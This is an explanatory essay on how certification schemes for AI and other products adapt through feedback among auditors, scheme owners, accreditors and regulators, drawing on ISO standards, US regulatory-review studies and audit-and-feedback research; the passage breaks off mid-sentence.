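# How certification schemes adapt: feedback between auditors, standards bodies and regulators

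## What certification is and the three levels at which it can change

Certification vouches for something to people who cannot examine it themselves. An independent body checks a product, service, person or organisation against written requirements and issues a certificate if it meets them. Household appliances, medical devices and fair-trade coffee have carried certificates for decades. Certificates for artificial intelligence (AI) are newer. The first schemes appeared around 2020, and the first international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in 2023. Requirements reflect what their writers knew at the time, but AI products change from month to month. A scheme that certifies them therefore has to revise its requirements, and somebody has to notice which ones no longer work.

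### Why buyers and regulators rely on certificates

A bank can try out an AI customer service system for an afternoon, but the trial will not show whether the system gives worse answers to people who write in broken English, because that pattern emerges only over thousands of conversations. The trial also will not show how carefully the developer tested the system before selling it. Economists call this gap between what the developer knows and what the bank knows information asymmetry, and *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) treats certificates as a remedy for it. The paper borrows two terms from management research, credence attributes and Potemkin attributes. Credence attributes, such as bias, are qualities that an outsider can detect only through repeated observation or at great cost. Potemkin attributes, such as the amount of testing a product went through,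 are qualities that no outsider can detect. An independent assessor can collect enough observations to measure bias and can demand the records that show how much testing took place.

Regulators face the same gap across many more products. Few governments could employ enough inspectors to examine every product they regulate, so they let independent assessors do much of this work. The Department for Business and Trade states in *Conformity assessment and accreditation policy in the UK* (2023) that regulation should rely as far as possible on the assessment bodies that already serve the market. It also warns that badly applied assessment burdens businesses, blocks trade, slows innovation and confuses buyers.

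A certificate can mislead in two ways. Sometimes the product does not meet the requirements, because the assessor was careless or the company hid something. Cihon and colleagues call this symbol-substance decoupling. Sometimes the product meets every requirement, but the requirements fail to deliver what the scheme promised, which they call means-ends decoupling. Their example is a rule that requires developers to use a particular dataset because it represents different groups of people well. Once better datasets exist, the rule keeps developers from switching to them. Better auditing fixes careless certification, but even perfect enforcement of the outdated dataset rule leaves the harm in place until someone changes the rule.

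### The chain behind a certificate

In January 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had obtained a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 (Anthropic, 2025). The case illustrates who does what in certification.

The chain starts with the standard, the document that states the requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage its work on AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it jointly, but they have no further role in certification. ISO issues no certificates and forbids others to use its logo in connection with a certificate.

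Certifying against a standard also requires rules on who may test, by what method, how often, and what the certificate means. These rules make up the certification scheme, and the organisation that writes and revises them is the scheme owner. According to the draft revision of ISO/IEC 17067, ISO's guide for people who run schemes, an owner may be a public authority, a trade association, a non-governmental organisation or a certification body (ISO, 2025). For ISO/IEC 42001, ISO's committees and the certification bodies in effect share the owner's job. The committees wrote the requirements and the general rules for auditing them, and each certification body sets the remaining rules.

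The certification body's auditors (from Schellman Compliance, in Anthropic's case) study the evidence and record a nonconformity wherever the organisation falls short of a requirement. The body then grants or refuses the certificate, and can withdraw it later. Its independence makes certification a stronger form of assurance than a company's declaration about its own product or an inspection by a customer, who has an interest in the result.

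An accreditation body checks that certification bodies are competent and impartial. The Department for Business and Trade's *Accreditation* guidance calls this "checking the checkers". Schellman's accreditor was the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States. Britain recognises a single national accreditor, the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS). Certification bodies that work across borders may hold several accreditations. BSI (2026), a British certifier, announced in March that it held three for ISO/IEC 42001, from American, British and Dutch accreditors. Where the product is regulated, the regulator may require a certificate before the product goes on sale, accept one as evidence, or ignore the scheme.

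Most of the money in this chain comes from the company being examined. The company pays the certification body, which pays the accreditor. UKAS, a non-profit accreditor, is funded mainly by such fees, with government help for particular projects. The scheme owner may charge for the use of its scheme. European Accreditation's *EA procedure and criteria for the evaluation of conformity assessment schemes* (2023), the common rules of Europe's national accreditors, requires an owner that wants them to accept its scheme to be prepared to pay for the evaluation. ISO (2025) charges 159 Swiss francs for a copy of ISO/IEC 42006, its rules for bodies that certify AI management systems.

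The payment from company to certification body is the problematic one because certification bodies compete. Once UKAS has recognised a scheme, any certification body can seek accreditation for it, so a company that dislikes a strict certifier may be able to find another. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 4* (2016), an accreditor's summary of the rules for certifying management systems, treats a client's payment as a threat to impartiality. The Italian accreditor Accredia (2019) gives particular attention to certification bodies with few clients, or with one client that outweighs the rest. The rules contain safeguards, including a ban on selling management-system consultancy (IAS, *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 5*, 2021), but how well they protect an auditor's independence is disputed.

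Authority in a certification scheme does not depend on who pays whom. A company that disputes a decision appeals first to the certification body that made it, and under ISO's draft guide an unresolved appeal can go on to the scheme owner. The owner may also repeat or re-examine finished audits, so certification bodies know that someone may check their work. An accreditor can suspend, narrow or withdraw a certification body's accreditation. It judges whether the certification body is competent, but does not decide whether a given company passes. The government oversees the accreditor, and in Britain it appoints UKAS, sets its priorities each year and monitors it regularly.

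Unless the law sets a scheme's requirements, only the scheme owner decides them. European accreditors insist on this division and may not own schemes themselves. They check that a scheme's rules do not contradict the ISO standard for certification bodies and that the owner took proper care to validate the scheme, but their acceptance is not a judgement of its usefulness. European Accreditation leaves responsibility for a scheme's technical soundness entirely with the owner. A scheme can therefore test for outdated problems without anyone necessarily noticing, even if its auditors are competent, its certificates honest and its accreditation record clean. The owner must show that the market wants the scheme and give accreditors a way to comment on how it runs, and ISO advises a periodic review, but it is largely up to the owner whether to act on this feedback.

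### Products and management systems

Anthropic's certificate covers a management system, meaning the policies, procedures and responsibilities through which an organisation runs some part of its work. It certifies that the company has a framework for identifying and reducing the risks of its AI systems, but does not rate any Claude model. This can be confusing because companies often describe the scope of such certificates by listing products. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers four named AI services, and its first follow-up audit ended in November 2025 with no findings. That result concerns how Amazon manages the services, so a buyer would need another source to learn how often one of them gives a wrong answer.

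Product certification examines the product itself. Malta launched an early scheme of this kind for AI in the summer of 2020. An applicant would seek a certificate for one AI system in one particular use, a dedicated state authority would review the application, and an accredited auditor would confirm the result. Most systems would need two extra pieces of software: a "harness" to keep specified failures under control, and a "forensic node", physically located in Malta, to log the system's activity. The scheme was carefully thought out, but nobody had applied when Cihon and colleagues described it in May 2021.

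ANAB lists ISO/IEC 17021-1 as the standard for bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 17065 for those that certify products, processes and services. The value of a product certificate depends heavily on what happens after the first test. In the simplest type of scheme on ISO's list, the certification body tests a sample once, and its attestation does not cover later production. In more demanding types, it keeps taking samples from the factory or the shops, and may also audit the manufacturer's management system. A single test makes some sense for a kettle, but if a developer changes software every few weeks, customers have probably stopped using the version that was tested.

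Requirements for management systems become outdated more slowly, because a duty to look for new risks still applies when new risks appear, but buyers learn less from them. Cihon and colleagues recommend that AI schemes rely on criteria of lasting value, such as ethics training for developers, and adjust the technical criteria as the technology changes.

### Voluntary certificates and assessment required by law

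The Maltese scheme was voluntary, as is certification under ISO/IEC 42001, but organisations in other fields have less choice. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), three blog posts from the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), gives the examples of aerospace, nuclear safety, food safety and medical devices, where organisations use certification to show that they meet regulatory requirements. The EU's AI Act follows this model for some high-risk systems, which need assessment by a notified body, a certification body that a member state has designated.

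Where no law applies, companies seek certificates because customers reward them. But some industries require certification in their contracts, as ISO points out, and a supplier whose largest customer insists on a certificate has little real choice. Accreditation is also voluntary in most countries, according to *What is certification*, an explainer from IAF, then the international association of accreditors. A certifier can therefore operate without anyone checking it, and British certification bodies have complained to the government that a growing number do.

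The owner of a voluntary certification scheme can rewrite its requirements alone, but companies that dislike the stricter version can let their certificates lapse, which they can't do when certification is required by law. Mandatory schemes can be slower to change, because a regulator or legislature may have to act first. Cihon and colleagues report higher compliance in mandatory programmes, although some research finds voluntary ones more cost-effective. For AI, CDEI thought the two might work side by side, with binding rules on safety and robustness and voluntary certificates for qualities such as fairness and explainability.

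### Three levels of adaptation

The CDEI published its posts in July 2023, after asking experts in cybersecurity, aerospace, sustainability, nuclear safety, bioethics and medical devices what had and had not worked in their fields. It was mainly interested in a future profession of AI assurance, made up of people and firms who check AI systems for others. The CDEI found that adaptability was one of the traits of effective schemes, and it described three levels at which schemes can adapt.

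The smallest level is the single audit, in which an auditor shares the results with the audited organisation so that it can see where to improve. The organisation changes, but the scheme does not. At the scheme level, the owner revises the scheme. The CDEI writes that "metrics can be updated, increasing reliability and impact", where a metric is a quantity or test result that the scheme uses to judge whether a product or organisation meets a requirement. The increase is an assumption, since a new metric can be worse than the one it replaces. The sector level covers all the schemes in a field. New schemes appear, some of them from newcomers, when the technology or the law has changed too much for existing schemes to adapt, and other schemes close.

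Changes at these levels depend on different parties. An auditor and a company can act on a finding without anyone's permission. A new requirement needs a decision by the scheme owner and, if European accreditors have jointly accepted the scheme, a comment period among them, normally of at least 30 days. No party in the chain has the job of starting the schemes a field lacks or closing those it no longer needs. British policy leaves the creation of schemes to market demand, or to regulators where the public interest justifies it, and treats schemes driven by businesses that sell assessments with caution.

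The CDEI discussed adaptability in terms of a tension between robustness and flexibility. A robust scheme withstands pressure, especially pressure to certify things that do not deserve it. If certification bodies win clients by being lenient, poor certificates spread and reduce trust in the sound ones. A flexible scheme changes when the technology does. It is hard for a scheme to be both very robust and very flexible. Fixed rules let buyers compare certificates from different years but may test for problems that have become less important, while constant revision leaves buyers unsure what an older certificate was worth. ISO's draft guide describes a related trade-off over how detailed the rules should be. General rules fit many cases, but certification bodies apply them differently; very detailed rules give consistent results but can delay improvements. The CDEI heard a similar point about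 cybersecurity, where more detailed certificates tend to have shorter useful lives.

Flexibility sometimes makes a scheme more robust. The CDEI gives the example of removing a certification body that performs badly. Its advice on admitting new bodies is less specific. It recommends setting the bar for accreditation "appropriately", since a low bar lets in weak assessors and a high one keeps out startups with better methods.

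The CDEI's account of adaptation is a sketch that covers the three levels in three sentences and does not work out the conditions under which any of them succeeds. It did not explain why an auditor would report unwelcome results to the company that pays it. It recommended continual monitoring without settling who should monitor what or who should receive the results, and it left open who would pay for a new scheme before it has customers. These gaps exist in current practice too. ISO's draft guide, for example, leaves each scheme to decide whether certification bodies report to the scheme's owner at all. The division into levels is still useful because progress at one level can hide decline at another. Every company in a scheme can fix every fault its auditor finds while the test they all pass becomes worse at detecting the faults that matter.

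### An invented scheme for AI customer-service agents

The mechanics of certification are easier to follow in an invented scheme than in a real one for AI agents, such as AIUC-1. Suppose a non-profit association owns a voluntary scheme for AI agents that serve customers for shops, airlines and banks. These agents can answer questions and take actions such as changing a booking. Forty companies hold certificates. To certify an agent, a certification body runs it through 1,000 test scenarios that the association wrote and keeps hidden so that companies cannot rehearse the answers. In one scenario, a caller asks for another customer's address. In another, an angry passenger demands compensation that the airline's policy does not allow. The agent passes if it handles a large enough share of the scenarios correctly. Each company pays its certification body, which pays the association to use the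 test.

A change at the audit level would begin with one company's agent. The auditor might tell an airline that its agent reveals booking details to callers who give only a surname, and the airline would add an identity check without the other 39 companies being affected. At the scheme level, the association might learn that many agents can now issue refunds on their own, while its scenarios were written when agents could only talk about refunds. It would replace 200 of the old scenarios with new ones about payments, and all 40 companies would have to pass the revised test. A sector-level change might come when customers start using their own AI agents to negotiate with the companies' agents. Because the association's test was built around human callers, a different organisation might found a scheme for dealings between agents. Some of the 40 companies would move to it, and the association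 would have to decide whether its own scheme was still needed.

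## The difference between adapting and merely changing

In the invented scheme for customer-service agents, the association replaced 200 of its 1,000 test scenarios. The scheme would have adapted if the association had heard that certified agents were paying refunds to the wrong people and had written the new scenarios to catch that fault. If a large member had asked for an easier test instead, the association could have replaced as many scenarios and left customers worse protected.

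Researchers who study government regulation draw a similar distinction. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) reserve the term "planned adaptation" for rules that come with advance commitments that the rule-maker will re-examine the rule from scratch and that somebody will systematically try to produce new facts for that re-examination. The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC) uses nearly the same definition in *A short introduction to 'Planned Adaptive Regulation'* (2015), but expects the re-examination to recur.

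In certification several organisations share these tasks, so a definition has to settle who does what. A scheme is adaptive if it meets four conditions:

- **Evidence.** Somebody gathers information on how well the scheme's own requirements work.
- **Duty.** A particular body has to consider that information.
- **Power.** The same body can change the rules.
- **Check.** Somebody finds out afterwards whether the change did what it was meant to do.

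The evidence has to be about the scheme, not only the companies in it. If 95% of agents pass the association's test, the agents may be good or the test may be easy, and the pass rate alone does not show which. Complaints about certified agents would be more useful, especially if the association could compare them with complaints about uncertified ones. ISO's draft guide allows an owner to run a scheme without any such information.

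### Four changes that look like adaptation

Suppose the association lowers its pass mark from 90% to 80% after several companies complain that they keep failing. It has the power to do this, but no evidence that an agent scoring 80% is good enough for customers, so the scheme has changed without adapting. The change would count as adapting if the companies had shown that the test marked correct answers as wrong. Companies subject to a rule often notice its faults first, and their self-interest does not make them mistaken. But they have little reason to report agents that passed and then harmed customers, so the association has to look for those cases itself.

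A scandal produces plenty of evidence, but only after the damage. In 1974, cargo doors on some DC-10 airliners failed in flight. Critics charged that the manufacturer, the White House and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, had resisted recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. If the critics were right, the evidence already existed, but the people with the power to use it had not. In 1975 Congress made the NTSB independent, and FAA staff now have no part in its deliberations on the probable cause of a crash. This reform was forced, so it does not count as adaptation, but it did improve the arrangements for learning from later accidents.

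A fixed review date does not guarantee that a committee will ask whether its standard worked. The committee can meet in the fifth year, tidy the definitions and publish a new edition without doing so. *Dynamic Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2017) quotes two US government lawyers who observed that a formal review may take place "simply because its time has come". A scheduled review is useful if somebody has been collecting evidence since the last one, because the committee can consider it without waiting for a disaster. Otherwise the committee has to review the standard without evidence.

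Some organisations collect evidence about their rules but don't use it to change them. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, ran what McCray and colleagues describe as a lively programme of studies on the effects of its past rules. None of the agency staff they interviewed knew of a case in which it had used the studies to adjust those rules. A certification scheme could easily have the same problem if it collected every audit report in a database but made no one responsible for reading them.

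### Changing products and continuous monitoring

A scheme can keep up with a changing product without adapting. If the airline updates its agent every month, the certification body might retest each version against the same 1,000 scenarios. The certificate would then always refer to the version in use, even if the scenarios were years out of date. Similarly, under its "adaptive pathways" for new drugs, the European Medicines Agency grants approval in stages as data come in but keeps the same standards for judging benefits and risks, according to IRGC's conference report *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016).

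Continuous monitoring goes further, because it covers what a product does after approval. A certification body might read a sample of the airline agent's conversations every day and suspend the certificate if it found problems. This would protect the airline's customers, but it would not by itself change the test that the other 39 companies pass. Monitoring contributes to adaptation when somebody looks for patterns across products and can revise the requirements in response. The NTSB, for example, keeps a database of civil aviation accidents to find patterns that studying individual crashes would miss.

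McCray and colleagues define adaptation more broadly. They count the US Food and Drug Administration's surveillance of medicines already on sale as a weak form of planned adaptation, because the agency can revisit its approval of a drug. The equivalent in certification would be withdrawing one company's certificate. Under the four conditions above, that enforces the existing rules, and the scheme adapts only if its owner also asks why the product passed the test.

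### Single-loop and double-loop learning

The organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished two ways of correcting an error. In single-loop learning, an organisation fixes the error and keeps its policies and objectives. They compared this to a thermostat, which turns the heat on or off to hold a room at a set temperature. In double-loop learning, the organisation fixes the error by changing its policies, norms or objectives, much as people in the room might question the set temperature. *Chris Argyris*, a profile on the education site infed.org, explains that they called such settings "governing variables", which people try to keep within acceptable limits.

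Learning at the audit level of certification is mostly single-loop. When the airline adds an identity check after its audit, the requirement stays the same. Double-loop learning is possible at the scheme level, because the scheme's owner can change the requirement that auditors measure everyone against.

The match is loose, however. An audit might lead the airline to ask whether an AI agent should handle bookings at all, which would be double-loop learning inside one company. And a scheme owner can publish many editions of a standard while doing only single-loop learning. If the association only rewrites scenarios that have leaked to the companies, it is keeping the existing test usable. Double-loop learning would require it to ask whether handling scripted calls correctly is still a good sign that an agent treats customers well.

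Argyris thought that most people find this second kind of question hard to ask at work. They try to win and avoid embarrassment, he argued, so they withhold information that would call their assumptions into question, especially when the stakes are high. A scheme owner has an obvious reason to do the same, since admitting that a test is poor casts doubt on every certificate issued under it. The evidence for the general theory is weaker than its fame suggests. Argyris or his associates did most of the research on it, as the infed.org profile notes. *Revitalizing double-loop learning in organizational contexts* (Auqui-Caceres and Furlan, 2023) reviewed 128 studies and concluded that the idea, though widely cited, had influenced research and practice only superficially because it is hard to define and carry out. For certification, the idea is more useful as a way to sort changes than as a proven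 method for producing them.

"Triple-loop learning", a term some management writers use for a deeper kind of change, is a doubtful label for change at the sector level, even though certification has three levels. *The origins and conceptualizations of 'triple-loop' learning* (Tosey, Visser and Saunders, 2012) found that the term had three different meanings and little empirical support. Some writers mean a level beyond double-loop learning. Others mean learning how to learn, which Argyris and Schön had discussed as "deutero-learning". Still others draw on the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who wrote of rare and profound changes in a person's character. Argyris and Schön did not use the term triple-loop learning in their 1978 book. Both Schön and Tosey's team doubted that anything lies beyond double-loop learning, since it already includes changes to an organisation's governing variables.

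*The Ever-Changing Personality* (Fahrenbach and Kragulj, 2019) defends the version that comes from Bateson. It argues that an organisation's identity can change gradually through its routines, much as repeated behaviour can change a personality. The argument rests on an analogy with research on individuals, and the paper did not study any organisation. *Levels of learning* (Visser, Chiva and Tosey, 2018) listed 20 rival sets of levels proposed since 1963 and judged the wider field rich in concepts but poor in empirical research.

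Only one of the three meanings, learning how to learn, clearly applies here. Congress changed how American aviation learns from accidents when it made the NTSB independent, and a scheme owner does something similar when it sets up a better way to collect complaints. None of the three fits the sector level well, because a newcomer can found a scheme for dealings between AI agents without any existing organisation having learned anything.

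### What a survey of US regulation found

McCray and colleagues wanted to know how often US regulators reopen their own rules, mainly in environmental protection, health and safety. They started with a published summary of reports from nearly 40 agencies, which President George H. W. Bush had told in 1992 to re-examine all their regulations within 90 days. The summary yielded only 11 candidates. Lawyers, agency staff and others suggested 12 more, and nine government-wide initiatives brought the total to 32.

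The researchers then checked whether each initiative had taken place and had affected the substance of the rules. They eliminated more than half. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that agencies had kept any of them. They also could not confirm that the FAA had carried out a plan to ask the public regularly for its "worst three" rules. They eliminated others because agencies had changed rules without seeking new facts, or had sought facts but left the rules as they were. The five remaining programmes covered air pollution, aviation safety, drug safety, recommended nutrient intakes for people and nutrient requirements for animals.

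The researchers looked for promising programmes and searched informally, so five out of 32 is not an estimate of how often rules change. Wagner and colleagues followed 183 rules from four programmes at three US agencies and counted 462 revisions, with most rules revised at least once. Pressure from regulated parties drove many of these revisions, and agencies often made them without inviting public comment. Wagner and colleagues see some merit in this, since an agency can focus its limited time on rules that cause trouble, but they warn that it may favour well-organised groups over the general public. The two studies suggest that American rules change often, but that arrangements to find out whether they work are rare.

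The air pollution programme is the most developed of the five. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on the concentration of six pollutants in outdoor air to protect health. In 1977 Congress ordered a review of these limits every five years, a last-minute detail added while the House and Senate were reconciling their versions of a bill. A review starts in the EPA's research office, where staff summarise what is known about how a pollutant affects people. A committee of outside scientists then decides whether the summary is sound and up to date. The EPA's policy officials wait for that decision before considering whether to recommend a new limit to the head of the agency. Meanwhile, the EPA measures air quality across the country to see which areas exceed the current limit.

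Congress also gave the EPA much more money than it had requested for research on particulate matter, the tiny particles in smoke and dust. The National Academies, an independent scientific body, helped direct a ten-year research programme at the questions that coming reviews would have to answer. The early limits dealt with visible black smoke and counted all suspended particles. Studies later linked the worst health effects to smaller particles, so the EPA changed the measure, first to particles under 10 micrometres across and later to those under 2.5. Changing the measure was closer to double-loop learning than tightening the limit on total particles, which would have been single-loop learning.

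The programme meets all four conditions, but its weak point is the duty to review. The EPA has repeatedly missed the five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to. Even so, by the time of the survey it had completed reviews for all six pollutants, and had loosened some limits and tightened others.

All five programmes kept the people who assess the evidence apart from those who decide on the rule. This protects the assessment from political pressure, and a scheme owner could do the same by asking outside experts to judge how well its test works. McCray and colleagues also noticed that no agency had championed such a system for itself. In the three most prominent cases, the push came from outside, often from Congress. Agency officials worried about looking inconsistent and about enforcing a rule that might soon change, and some said they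 barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone revisit old ones. Established programmes can also lose their funding. Scientists once reviewed the human nutrient recommendations about every five years, but core funding ended in 1995 and the programme now depends on sponsors assembled for each review.

### Why one review is not enough

The 90-day exercise of 1992 was a one-off review, and an economist who had advised on the administration's regulatory reforms later found it hard to identify specific changes that resulted from it. Bennear and Wiener (2021) argue for repeated reviews instead in *Periodic Review of Agency Regulation*. A rule reflects what its makers knew when they wrote it. A single review can update the rule, but the revised version will gradually become outdated too. Repeated reviews can correct the rule each time and show whether the forecasts behind the previous version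 came true. A scheme that reviews its requirements only once has therefore not met the condition of checking its changes.

American law already contains many requirements for periodic review. In *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, Bennear and Wiener report at least 20 statutes that require reviews at a stated interval and at least 20 more that require them "periodically" or "from time to time". Agencies carry them out inconsistently. Interviews with staff at several agencies suggested that reviews are more likely to happen when a statute requires them, when the interval is a definite number of years, and when the agency treats evaluation as part of its normal work. The reviews of air pollution standards and the national dietary guidelines were among the most successful, and both have expert advisory committees. Where reviews worked best, staff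 gathered data continuously instead of rushing to finish a report by the due date.

That requires planning from the start, which rule-makers have a reason to avoid. If a new rule requires companies to report data, the expense may count as a cost of the rule and make it harder to justify. Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, argue that progress has also been slow because governments have often assigned reviews to institutions that do not suit the goal, which may be to keep rules relevant, to improve them or to learn how to regulate better.

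Bennear and Wiener do not recommend periodic review for every rule. It takes staff away from other work and is most useful where knowledge or technology changes quickly. AI certification is such a case, although how often to revise a given scheme is a separate question.

### The objection from predictability

A company that spends a year preparing for a certificate wants to know that the requirements will still apply when it finishes. At the IRGC's conference in 2016, Kenneth Oye, who also worked on the US survey, explained that established firms tend to resist revisable rules because they have already succeeded under the existing ones and fear that revisions will only make them stricter. McCray and colleagues speculate that some firms would rather keep a badly designed rule than face a new one that upsets their plans. Campaign groups may be wary too, because they would have to argue the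 same case against richer opponents at every review.

Revisable rules can also help companies escape commitments. A company that expects a review in three years may delay complying in the hope that the requirement will be dropped. In 2012 the US government set fuel-economy targets for cars up to 2025, with a review due partway through. Oil prices then fell far below forecasts, which reduced the fuel savings that had helped to justify the targets. IRGC reported in 2016 that the original cost-benefit case was at risk and that the review might prove politically difficult. The lower prices were a legitimate reason to reconsider the targets, but a carmaker that had never wanted them would also have welcomed the review.

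The IRGC answers that rules in a fast-moving field will change anyway. Without planned reviews, they drift out of date until high costs or a crisis force an abrupt overhaul, which is harder to prepare for than a review with a known date. This is persuasive about timing, since a company can plan around a review in 2029. But the company still cannot know what the review will decide. The 462 revisions that Wagner and colleagues counted show that leaving reviews out of a rule does not keep lobbyists away either. A scheme owner can reduce the uncertainty by announcing in advance what evidence would justify a change, and can make evasion harder by keeping the current requirements in force until the review is complete.

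Bennear and Wiener suggest that opponents may accept a new rule more readily if they know they will get another chance to contest it. Leaving rules unchanged also has drawbacks that are easy to overlook. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told the IRGC conference about rules that require extra metal in cast parts. Regulators introduced them when casting was poorly understood, and they remain in force even though engineers now understand it well.

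## Feedback from auditors to the organisations they audit

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, the auditor finds the faults, and the organisation works out why they happened and how to fix them.

### From finding to follow-up

Suppose the airline from the invented scheme also wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the way it manages AI. The standard requires organisations to assess the risks when they propose significant changes. An auditor picks 12 changes that the airline made to its customer-service agent over the past year and asks for the risk assessment behind each one. The airline can produce only nine. One of the other three changes let the agent look up a booking from a surname alone.

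The auditor has to write this down so that the airline can check it. Under the 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 17021-1, the auditor must record a nonconformity against a specific requirement and describe the evidence in detail. Here, the auditor would cite the requirement on risk assessment and list the three changes, rather than just write "weak change control". The two sides then discuss the finding, which gives the airline a chance to correct mistakes, perhaps by producing a misfiled tenth assessment. If they still disagree, the audit team records the disagreement.

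The auditor also grades the finding. A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. Several minor ones about the same requirement can amount to a major one, because together they may point to a systemic failure. A single missing assessment would probably be minor. Three missing out of 12, including one that exposed customers' bookings, give the auditor good reason to doubt that the airline controls its changes at all, though two competent auditors could grade this case differently. The certification body must verify the remedy for a major nonconformity before issuing a certificate, but for a minor one it only has to accept the airline's plan.

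The airline must then analyse the cause. It might discover that its engineers assessed every new software release but not their edits to the agent's written instructions, because they did not think of those edits as changes. ISO/IEC 17021-1 distinguishes a correction, which deals with the fault, from a corrective action, which deals with its cause. The airline's correction would be to assess the three changes and add an identity check. Its corrective action would be to alter its release process so that nobody can edit the instructions without an assessment. A company that makes only the correction will probably receive the same finding next year about different changes.

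The certification body reviews the airline's explanation and remedies, and checks whether the remedies worked, either from documents or by sending an auditor back. If it cannot verify the remedy for a major nonconformity within six months of the main audit, it must repeat that audit before recommending a first certificate. After certification, auditors return at least once each calendar year, except in years when the certificate is up for renewal, and look at what the airline did about earlier findings. They would probably pick a new sample of changes and read a few of the assessments, since engineers can satisfy a new rule by filling in a form without thinking about the risks.

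This timetable suits organisations that change slowly, but an airline that edits its agent every week will make about 50 more changes before the auditors return.

### The ban on consultancy

ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids auditors to suggest the cause of a nonconformity or a solution to it, even if they have seen the same fault at other companies and know how to fix it. This follows from a wider ban on management-system consultancy, which includes writing a client's procedures and giving specific advice on how to set up or run its system. Anyone who has given a company such advice must normally wait two years before taking part in its certification.

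Auditors may still explain what a requirement means and why it exists, describe general methods, and share good practice that is not confidential. They may also record "opportunities for improvement" in areas that already meet the requirements, but may not use that label to soften a nonconformity. They can give general information but cannot design a solution for one client. An auditor could mention that many companies treat edits to an agent's instructions as software changes, but could not redesign the airline's release form. This limit is hard to enforce because an experienced auditor can hint at a solution by choosing which good practice to describe.

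The main argument for the ban is that auditors who design a remedy will later have to judge it, and few people are strict about their own work. A certification body that sold advice could also profit from finding faults, or go easy on the clients who bought its help. A more practical argument is that the airline's engineers know how their releases work, so they are better placed to find the real cause than an auditor who has spent three days in the building. If the auditor names a likely cause, the airline has an incentive to agree, fix it and stop looking for others.

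The ban also wastes knowledge, because a small company that cannot solve a problem has to hire a consultant, who must first learn what the auditor already knows. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a system of audits for the developers of the most capable AI models, with reports that contain recommendations as well as conclusions. An auditor can make recommendations without breaking the ban, for example by recommending that the airline bring all edits under its release process and leaving the method to the airline. Such a recommendation, however, comes close to restating the requirement.

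One compromise is to have people other than the auditors give the advice. Washington State's workplace safety regulator, for instance, makes both enforcement and consultation visits, and *The evidence is in*, a news article on workplace safety, cites a study of both. A scheme owner could fund an advice service that has no part in certification decisions. Whether this is worth the money depends on how much more a company improves when it gets specific advice as well as a list of faults.

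### Evidence from health care

The best evidence on that question comes from medicine. Hospitals and health services often measure how frequently doctors follow a recommended practice and show them the results, a method called audit and feedback. Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Audit and feedback*, reviewed 292 randomised trials of the method for Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews of medical research. The 2026 version reports the same figures, and both draw on trials up to June 2020. In 81% of the trials the feedback went to doctors, and the most common subjects were prescribing and ordering tests.

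Feedback usually helped a little. In 177 trials that compared it with a control group, the median improvement was 2.7 percentage points. A quarter of the results showed no improvement or a decline, and another quarter showed gains of 8.6 points or more. When the reviewers gave more weight to larger samples, the average gain was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). If doctors had been following a recommendation for 60% of patients, a gain of that size would raise the figure to about 66%. The reviewers had moderate confidence in this estimate, partly because 39% of the trials had a high risk of bias. Most trials also combined feedback with other measures, such as training or reminders, and the gains were larger when there were more of these measures.

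An earlier Cochrane review of 140 trials found a median gain of 4.3 points, according to *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods*, a study of clinical audits in Britain. The typical effect therefore shrank as the number of trials doubled.

The form of the feedback seems to matter. Ivers and colleagues found larger gains when:

- the recipients had been performing poorly to begin with;
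- the data covered an individual's own work, not a team's;
- the feedback compared the recipient with top performers or a benchmark;
- a respected colleague who already knew the recipient was involved;
- recipients could discuss the results instead of only reading them;
- the feedback came with a specific action plan and help in carrying it out.

Most of these findings rest on comparisons between trials, which may have differed in other ways. Trials that randomly assigned people to different kinds of feedback provide stronger evidence. They support comparing recipients with their peers over giving no comparison, and designing feedback so that recipients can see the most important problems and act on them.

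The earlier review linked repeated feedback to larger effects, but the new one unexpectedly linked it to smaller ones, perhaps because researchers repeat feedback when a problem is hard to fix. Whatever the reason, a certification body cannot assume that a company will improve just because auditors visit every year.

A typical nonconformity report lacks several features on this list. It concerns the whole organisation, comes from a visitor, doesn't compare the organisation with other companies and, because of the ban on consultancy, contains no action plan. The airline can make up for some of this by giving each finding to a named engineer and asking a trusted manager to work out a plan with that engineer. The certification body could supply the comparison, for example by telling the airline that the best companies it audits assess every change. The CDEI suggested that benchmarks could drive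 improvement in AI assurance, and the medical trials offer some support for this idea. However, the choice of benchmark matters, since Ivers and colleagues found no significant benefit from comparing people with the average of their peers.

The trials are only limited evidence against the ban on consultancy, because they suggest that specific advice helps but not that it has to come from the person who decides whether the recipient passes.

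The doctors in these trials also had no certificate to lose, and that risk is the defining feature of certification. A company that could lose its certificate might work harder to fix its faults, or it might hide them from the auditor. Getting an airline to change how it releases software may also be harder than getting a doctor to order fewer tests.

### Evidence from workplace inspections

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the state of California had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen. According to a US Department of Labor summary, the researchers compared changes over time in the two groups. Random selection matters because inspectors often go where accidents have happened, and injuries tend to fall after an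 unusually bad year whether or not anyone inspects.

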